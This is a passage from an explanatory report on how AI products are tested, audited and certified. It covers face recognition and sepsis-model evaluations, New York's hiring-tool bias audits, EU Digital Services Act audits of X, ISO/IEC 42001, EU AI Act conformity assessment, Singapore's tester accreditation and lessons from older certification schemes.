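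A year earlier, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. In the United States, police wrongly jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months on the basis of face recognition results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. On 4 November 2026, the British government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

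NPL's measurement was good enough to act on in 2024. For more than a year afterwards, the public didn't know about it, and only the people who had bought and used the software could act on it.

### Outside researchers and a regulator

Researchers with no official role can also measure a product in use if they have their own record of the right answers, as a hospital does. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan compared the scores of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with what had happened to the university hospital's patients. Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, had developed the model, and it was much less accurate in Michigan than the company had reported.

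Even with complete records, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 60 of them, but 40 of the flags come after a doctor has already ordered treatment. The model detected 60% of the cases and gave a useful warning in 20%, so a developer and a hospital could honestly publish very different figures.

Other researchers have checked whether companies run the model they name. Some developers publish a model's weights, and other companies sell online access to the model. Customers can't see which weights a company has loaded, but anyone with enough computing power can run the published ones and compare the answers. In 2024 researchers at Stanford did this for services offering Meta's Llama models, and some of the services' answers differed statistically from those of the published weights.

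Such a test compares distributions of answers, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the published model answers "yes" in 700 of 1,000 attempts and the service does so in 620, the difference is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. The service is almost certainly running something different. The operator may have compressed the weights to save memory or changed a setting, so the result doesn't prove fraud. But an audit of the published model no longer describes what customers get. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no reference copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

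The US Federal Trade Commission used a simple accuracy measurement against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. In 2025 the Commission alleged that the detector was far less accurate on general writing than Workado had advertised, and that the company had developed it mainly on academic writing. A detector's accuracy depends on the kind of text it is tested on, so a buyer can learn very little from a single advertised percentage without a description of the test material.

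### Why assistants and agents are harder to measure

Each of these products does one defined task. A face search takes a picture and returns a list of candidates, and a text detector returns a verdict. The examiners could also check the output against correct answers that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, such as a barcode scan or a patient's later diagnosis. They had test material that the developer hadn't chosen, and they knew which version they were testing.

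An open-ended assistant is usually hard to test because its task is whatever the user asks for, and nobody has a list of everything people will ask. Its answers to a thousand questions about tax law reveal little about how it will respond to someone in distress. Many requests also have no single right answer, so the examiner has to rely on a panel of experts or a judge model.

Keeping test material from the developer is also harder with an online assistant. NIST and NPL run the software themselves, so the developer never sees the photographs, and NPL was able to use the same volunteers' pictures to test four companies' products over four years. An examiner who tests an online assistant sends every question to the provider. The provider can store the questions and train the next model on them, deliberately or not, and a good score the following year may then result only from that training.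 Writing new questions avoids this but makes results harder to compare from year to year.

The version of an assistant may change during the test, because the company behind it can replace the model at any time without changing the name. By contrast, version 5.5 of a face search program stays the same until someone installs another version.

To repeat a test of an agent exactly, an examiner must also keep the agent's surroundings fixed. An agent that books travel depends on websites that change hourly, and one unusual page early on can alter everything it does afterwards. An examiner can make the test repeatable by using a frozen copy of the websites, but the agent may recognise the copy as a test. A test on the live websites would be realistic but impossible to repeat exactly. NPL's new centre will have to deal with this problem to measure agents as well as it has measured cameras.

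Auditors can achieve most of the reliability of the face recognition tests by testing a narrower claim. If a shop's chatbot is supposed to explain the refund policy, auditors can write 500 realistic questions whose answers follow directly from the written policy, keep them private until the day of the test, and have the shop freeze and record the chatbot's configuration. The measured error rate would be about as reliable as NPL's figures, but it would apply only to refund questions put to that configuration. The shop would need other tests for customers' other questions.

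## What studies of legally required audits have found

When a law requires an audit, the audited company usually hires the auditor and supplies most of the data. Two such laws have been in force long enough for researchers to check the results: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms. Both require companies to publish at least a summary of their audits, so outsiders can compare the auditors' findings with other evidence.

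### What New York requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The company that built the tool has no duties under the law.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules, as described in *Null Compliance* (2024), limit this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose one employer gives the imaginary hiring tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while another reverses the weights. The law covers the tool only at the first employer, although both use the same model.

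An independent auditor is one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes interviews with people who offer these audits. They worked for data analytics companies, law firms and start-ups, and disagreed about what the job involved. Some only prepared employers for an audit by someone else. Others did the audit and also advised the client on how to reduce bias, which stricter auditors thought incompatible with independence. New York doesn't accredit any of them, and Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

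### The impact ratio

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool is exactly at the threshold. The rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, and can keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

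With 100 applicants per group, the ratio is very imprecise. The usual method calculates the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158

95% interval = 0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.158) ≈ 0.59 to 1.09

The result is compatible with women having anywhere from three-fifths of men's chance of advancing to a slightly better chance than men. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the 0.80 threshold. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.88, which still includes 0.80.

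For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The rules don't require the auditor to examine the cut-off that decides who reaches a recruiter, so the audit can miss a difference that matters to applicants. In the imaginary hiring tool, half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but at the employer's cut-off women are selected at 0.82 times the rate of men.

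### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for published audits, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' finds and emailed the employers. *Null Compliance* reports 18 confirmed audits and 13 confirmed notices to candidates, with only 11 employers having both.

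The true share of employers that publish audits is probably below 5%. The sample came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, with the addition of employers already known from a pilot study to have published audits. In March 2024, Groves counted about 20 employers with published audits among the more than 200,000 in the whole city.

Neither count gives the share of employers that broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no hiring tool, have one that it considers outside the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put its report where nobody finds it. It may also be breaking the law, knowingly or unknowingly. Suppose 20 of 400 employers publish an audit. The compliance rate is 80% if 25 of the 400 use a covered tool, but only 10% if 200 do. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders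 can count the employers that have complied but can't tell which of the others had to.

Employers' answers suggest that the law's scope accounts for much of the silence. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. Groves's interviewees described prospective clients who decided they were exempt because a person always made the final click. The interviewees attributed the law's narrow scope partly to lobbying by large employers and vendors.

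Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum penalty for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500 (365 days at $1,500 a day), and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers don't know why.

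The audits published in 2023 were favourable, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Auditors said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would break that rule. If they are right, the published audits are an unrepresentative sample, and their average result is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

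### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. About 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the rate of 9 in 386 ratios in the earlier reports, which had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have a 50% chance of including at least one that low. Many of the groups are also small, so a single low ratio in a long table is weak evidence of bias. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women.

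The data behind the ratio are a worse problem than the ratio itself. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Several employers reported identical figures for tools from the vendor HireVue. Because employers set different cut-offs, pooled results may not match any single employer's results.

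About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real records. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group nearly the same selection rate whatever the tool does, so a good result from such an audit provides no information about the tool.

Missing answers affect far more audits. In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios, as the rules require. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants advanced, and x applicants left the question blank, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

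s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The tool that advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men might also have screened 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's 50%.

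By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assigned them to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8, so a reader can't rely on them to show which side of 0.8 a tool is on.

Groves's interviews suggest why the data are so poor. Auditors often had to get the data from the vendor, which has no obligation under the law and may not want to cooperate. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or race and took this as proof that they couldn't be biased. One company assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women because that is the split in the American population.

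An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A regulator that read the reports closely would have seen the impossible ratios.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology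 office.

The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Those who did call might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, the helpline misrouted 75% of the calls.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. As of January 2026, it had not yet done these things. The interviews and demonstrations would matter most, because they could show whether an employer that claims to be exempt gives the tool's score as little weight as it says.

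### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

European auditors have a much wider task, checking dozens of duties that range from handling complaints to limiting risks to elections. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires every platform and search engine the European Commission has designated as very large to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that if an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then publishes a report on what it did about them.

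Several duties concern algorithms. A platform must explain the main factors its recommender systems use and offer a version of each system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It may not target advertisements at minors by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive personal data. It must also assess how its recommender and advertising systems contribute to wider risks.

An auditor can test such duties by experiment or by reading documents. To check the rule on minors, an auditor could open matching accounts for a 15-year-old and an adult, give them the same browsing history and compare the advertisements. The auditor could also confirm that the company has a policy against targeting minors. Both would be evidence, but only the experiment would reveal software that does not follow the policy. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected audits dealt with recommender systems and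 targeted advertising, and note that little is known about whether the audits can verify compliance.

The first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), the consultancy FTI, looked at more than policies. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI reported that X didn't show advertisements to users it knew were minors, but that its age checks were so weak that minors might see them anyway. It also found that one recommender system had no option without profiling. X added the option during the audit, too late for FTI to test it properly.

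### Opinions on the platforms

In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, published in late 2024, every report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Auditors were much more lenient on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, which are the law's central and vaguest requirements. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the 19 first-round reports and found negative conclusions on these duties for only one platform, X. Most auditors checked whether a risk assessment existed and matched the platform's paperwork, but let the platform define what counted as adequate.

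KPMG (2026) reports that in the second round of audits, published in late 2025, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the main auditors under the law, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. Platforms may have fixed some faults, but the share of negative conclusions can also fall when an auditor gives no conclusion on a duty that received a negative one the year before, as happened at X.

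### X, its auditors and the Commission

The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023. FTI gave its conclusions anyway, and its overall opinion in August 2024 was negative. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the investigation, and then hired another auditor, BDO. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) contains no conclusion on the ten provisions that the Commission was investigating.

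On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission didn't publish its reasoning. Outsiders can compare the decision with the audits only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the document (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
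|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design | Too few controls | No conclusion | Breach, over the "verified" checkmark |
| Searchable, reliable archive of advertisements | Complies, but impractical to use | No conclusion | Breach |
| Access to public data for researchers | Not covered in the summary of findings | No conclusion | Breach |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Negative on two provisions | No conclusion | Still under investigation |

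The archive of advertisements is the most useful comparison, because FTI and the Commission both examined it and disagreed. According to FTI's summary, X provided the archive as required and included all the required information. The European Commission found in its decision on X (2025) that the archive failed on both counts. A user could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and each report took 200 seconds, a delay the Commission found to be intentional. When its staff bypassed the delay, the same reports arrived in 15 seconds without errors. The archive also lacked the content of the advertisements.

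Many advertisements were missing from the archive altogether. A French researcher collected advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France and searched the archive for a random sample of 250. Only 58% were there, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. In a second sample, of 11,045 advertisements by some of the largest advertisers, 52% were there. X cited other studies that it said confirmed the archive's accuracy, but the Commission considered them less comparable because of their methods and smaller samples.

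The researcher's report is dated May 2024, when FTI's audit was under way. FTI also noted problems in the body of its report. It called the search output "overly challenging for the average user" and recorded that its test of the archive's automated interface had ended in an error. The Commission quoted both remarks against X, which had unsuccessfully cited the audit's conclusions in its defence. FTI's observations were more useful to the regulator than its verdict that the tool, which barely worked, was compliant with room for improvement.

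The comparison concerns only one platform, which the Commission chose to investigate because it already had suspicions, so it can't show how often auditors are wrong. The Commission's reading of the law may also not be final, because X's parent company has asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, according to EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026). A judge could interpret "searchable" more narrowly, but advertisements would still be missing from the archive.

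BDO's overall opinion on X was also "negative", but unlike FTI's, it was negative because BDO had been unable to assess the ten provisions. Without those provisions, its overall conclusion would have been "positive with comments". A reader who compared only the overall opinions would wrongly conclude that two successive auditors had found X breaking the law.

BDO explained that the Commission might hold evidence BDO hadn't seen. Four other platforms had received no opinion on systemic risks in the first round for the same reason. Albert traces this practice to guidance from an industry group to which BDO, KPMG, EY and Deloitte belong, and suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The argument has some force for a vague duty such as reducing risks to public debate, but it is weak for the archive, because anyone with a list of 250 advertisements can check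 whether they are there, whatever evidence the Commission holds. The practice also means that there is no auditor's judgement in cases where regulators already suspect a breach, possibly for years if appeals count as part of the investigation.

### The case for requiring audits

Zornetta (2026) regards the European audits as one of the law's most significant innovations. Platforms have long published transparency reports that nobody could verify and that critics saw as public relations. A compulsory audit at least adds an outside check. Supporters also argue that such laws create records, give auditors access they wouldn't otherwise have, and support a market of firms that can do audits.

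The evidence best supports the argument about records. Gerchick and colleagues could expose poor audits, and the Comptroller poor enforcement, only because employers had published something. The Commission was able to quote FTI. But records are easily lost unless someone preserves them. Some New York employers replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address, and the city keeps no central collection.

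The evidence on auditors' access is mixed. FTI saw internal documents and systems that no outside researcher could have seen. But X withheld some material as commercially or legally privileged, and FTI couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether X dealt diligently with reports of illegal content. In New York, the auditor's access depends largely on a vendor that the law doesn't bind.

A market for these audits exists, but that doesn't mean it rewards good work. In Europe, three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and FTI, the one auditor that gave negative conclusions on systemic risks, lost its client, X. X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and most platforms kept theirs, but other auditors will have noticed that FTI was replaced.

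Critics of both laws say that the measures are narrow, the audited company controls the data and little happens after a bad result. The studies support all three criticisms for New York. They give less support to the complaint about consequences in Europe, because the Commission fined X, although it based that case largely on its own tests and outside research. According to BDO's report, X was also responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed, so the audited company helped write the audit criteria as well as supply the evidence.

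There is little evidence that the audits have made any system fairer or safer. Auditors told Groves that Local Law 144 had led some clients to adopt better practices more widely, and X made a few changes during FTI's audit. These effects are modest, and the first was reported by people who sell audits. Nobody has measured whether New York's hiring tools treat applicants more equally than before, and nobody could do so reliably with so few published audits from a sample that employers selected themselves.

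Most of these faults come from how the two laws are written, so they don't show that compulsory audits can't work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register in a standard format, which would stop companies from quietly replacing old results. A register alone wouldn't solve null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would still submit nothing. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses a hiring tool and how much weight it gives the score. An inspector could then check a random sample of the employers that claimed to be exempt.

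## What certificates attest and how certified parties have turned out

A buyer without time to read an audit report may look for a certificate instead. In the AI market, an official-looking mark may cover a company's procedures, a product, or the firm that tested the product. Even if the provider of the imaginary hiring tool held a certificate for its procedures, declared that the tool conforms to European law, and hired an accredited tester, the tool could still advance 22% of men and 18% of women.

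| | Company | Product | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU conformity assessment | Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme |
| Who examines | A certifier that the company hires | Often the provider itself | AI Verify Foundation |
| What they examine | Policies, responsibilities, records | Quality management, technical documents, sometimes data and tests | Testing methods, track record, finances, capacity |
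| How long it holds | Three years, with yearly checks | Up to four or five years if an outside body certifies | 12 months |
| What it leaves untested | Whether any particular system works or is fair | How the system treats real users after its release | The systems that the firm's clients sell |

### A company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation decides which of its activities to include, assesses its own risks and chooses measures to address them. The certifier's auditors then read records and interview staff to check whether the arrangements meet the standard and whether people follow them. The standard sets no limit on a system's error rate or on how much that rate can differ between groups.

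The hiring tool's provider has a signed bias test for every release and could therefore get a certificate, even though none of those tests would reveal the four-point gap. The certificate would be evidence of the provider's care but only weak evidence about the tool. It would still be useful, because a provider that has to look for bias is more likely to find it than one that doesn't.

These certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. A provider that releases a new version every month would release 36 versions before its certificate expired.

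National accreditation boards use a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to judge whether a certifier is competent. India's board, NABCB (2026), assesses certifiers against it but doesn't divide its accreditation by sector, so a certifier can examine a bank and a hospital under the same approval. Each certifier also defines what its staff must know about the technology and law relevant to a client. As a result, two accredited certifiers may send auditors with very different knowledge of machine learning.

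Accreditation has lagged behind the standard. BSI, a British certification body, announced only in November 2025 that it had become the first body accredited for this work by UKAS, Britain's accreditation service (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). It also holds Dutch accreditation. A buyer should check whether the certifier was accredited when it signed the certificate.

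Companies can also promise more than their certifiers do. Cedars Digital (2026), which sells software for tracking carbon emissions, announced its certificate as a promise that the AI behind its products is "governed properly, without compromise". Its certifier, SGS, said the certificate showed that the company had set up a governance framework in line with international standards. SGS's description is the accurate one, but a customer would learn little from either statement about whether the software calculates emissions correctly.

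### A product under European law

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. They must show that a system meets these requirements before they sell it.

The rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission had proposed that the rules start only once standards were available. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

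| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from | Outside certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 | No outside certificate |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies official standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 | Up to four years |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 | Up to five years |

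The provider of the hiring tool will therefore assess its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it designed and monitors the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which many buyers know from toys and electrical goods. If an outside body has taken part, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark without a number means that the provider assessed itself.

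Finishing the official standards under the AI Act could reduce the number of face recognition systems that outsiders examine before sale. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the Act, a provider of biometric systems must use an outside body if the standards don't exist or if it applies them only in part. Once they are ready, a provider that follows them in full can choose to assess itself. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

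Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, outside assessors called notified bodies examine the provider's quality management system and technical documents, and can get full access to training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can get access to the trained model only after every other reasonable method has failed. Leaving the model until last makes sense when assessors are looking for a gap between groups, because records are more useful than weights for that, but it makes less sense for hidden behaviour, since an assessor may need to examine the model's internals to realise that something is wrong.

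An assessor cannot study how a product is used in practice before it goes on sale. For example, the test data may contain equal numbers of warehouse and office applicants, while the first large customer hires mainly for office jobs. Notified bodies must later audit the provider periodically, but these audits check whether it maintains its quality system, and further tests of the product are optional.

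Providers of biometric systems usually choose their own notified body. The 2026 amendments changed this for some systems built by the company that also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission chooses the notified body, and the provider pays that body directly.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits how long a certificate is valid and lets a notified body suspend or withdraw one if the system stops meeting the requirements. Any substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications, even for a system that keeps learning in use. This exemption resembles Ajarra and Basu's idea of declaring future updates before an audit, but the AI Act doesn't require their mathematical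 check that the updates preserve the audited property.

Older systems are exempt from these requirements until their design changes significantly. If a provider sells its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to others without any assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, even if it is biased.

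### A testing firm

Singapore accredits firms that test AI systems instead of certifying the systems. The scheme's founders created it because businesses struggled to identify capable testers when nobody had clearly defined a qualified one, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The cybersecurity non-profit CREST has opened a similar accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI. Before that, buyers had no independent way to check whether such a firm understood the technology, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

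The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accrediting firms that test AI systems. The foundation checks a firm's testing services against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for language-model applications. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and whether the firm can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free, and firms must renew it after a year.

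Chee reports that the regulator IMDA announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the accreditation recognises specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

The foundation warns buyers that a firm's accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems it tests are safe. An accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It leaves out later updates, differences in how a customer deploys the system, and problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The buyer is responsible for the remaining risks.

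The published accreditation criteria cover competence and process but not independence. One tester, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, argued in the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) that accreditation lets firms prove they are competent, independent and consistent. But none of the criteria concerns who chooses or pays the tester, so a firm could meet them all and still depend on one client for most of its income.

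The foundation accredits testers, but it also introduces them to customers and runs the sandbox in which they work. Four of the five accredited firms had carried out nine of the sandbox's 13 latest tests, so the foundation probably knew their work well. It charges no fee, so it loses no income when it rejects an applicant. But it wants the market to grow, and a long list of accredited firms is an easy way to show growth. Publishing how many applicants failed would help outsiders judge how strict it is. A practical examination would help more. The foundation could give each applicant several AI applications with planted faults and some without, and count the faults found and the false alarms.

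### Who buys a seal

These schemes are too new to show how certified AI companies turn out, but older certification markets offer some warnings. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites that paid for a seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices, were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. Sites that paid for a seal from BBBOnline, which was stricter about whom it accepted, were somewhat more likely to be trustworthy than the average site.

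A seal can have this effect even if buying it makes nobody less honest, because dishonest sellers have more reason to buy one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are dishonest, that a fifth of the dishonest sites and a tenth of the honest ones apply for a seal, and that the certifier accepts every applicant. The certified group then has 10 dishonest sites and 95 honest ones, so 9.5% of it is dishonest, compared with 4.5% of the uncertified sites. If the certifier rejected half of the dishonest applicants, both figures would be 5% and visitors would learn nothing from the seal, so the certifier has to reject more than half for the seal to be useful.

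Voluntary AI certificates could attract the wrong companies in the same way, or careful ones that already have good records to show. There seems to be no study comparing certified AI providers with uncertified ones, so buyers have no good reason to assume either.

Yearly renewal checks on an AI provider protect customers only if the certifier carries them out, and certifiers can skip them. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

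Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, see a similar danger in certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct. The subject is so broad and the standards so general that a certificate can be little more than empty talk. ISO/IEC 42001 carries some of the same risk, since it has to suit a hospital, a bank and a chatbot company. *Outsider Oversight* also describes how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. Even if the figure was right, it didn't address the main complaint against the company, which was about how it had collected images of people's faces.

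### A certified maker and a false claim of compliance

The French company PIP made breast implants under a quality system that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the material specified in its approved documents. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had implanted the products in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

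TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or ordered a test of the implants. The purchase records would have been useful, because a factory that sells more implants than the approved silicone it bought could fill must be using something else. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too and that testing the silicone was not its job. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine business records or test devices, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply.

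An AI company could deceive a certifier far more easily than PIP did, because copying a model is easier than hiding drums of silicone. It could show the certifier one version and run another. Under the AI Act, a notified body has better tools than TÜV Rheinland used, including access to data and the power to run its own tests, but it still starts from documents that the provider wrote. To guard against a substitution like PIP's, it would need to compare the approved version with the one customers use, without warning.

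The Israeli company accessiBe sold an AI tool meant to make websites usable by disabled people, and advertised that the tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used technical standard. In a 2025 case that involved no certifier, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that this claim was false and that the tool failed on basic parts of a page such as menus, headings and images. The company agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

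When sellers vouch for their own products, a customer can't tell a false claim from a true one until someone checks. European providers will at least have to keep documents that a regulator can demand, and risk a fine if they don't. The American regulator also had a specific standard to work with. Anyone can check whether an image on a web page has a text description for blind users, but it will be harder to prove that a hiring tool's provider took "appropriate" steps against bias.

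### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make paid auditors more truthful comes from a trial of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state has long required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in New York's bias audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year randomised trial, which the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants.

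About half of the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could neither reward nor punish its auditor.
- They sent technicians to repeat about a fifth of the measurements, chosen at random, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their reports were.

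Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking implausibly clean.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Emissions from the plants they audited also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

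Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so they clearly knew how to measure smoke. An accreditation scheme that tested only their skills would have approved them all, and most of the false reports would have continued.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without re-checks, for example, if plants bribed whichever auditor they were assigned. A government that copied only the cheapest change couldn't count on the same result.

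### What carries over to AI

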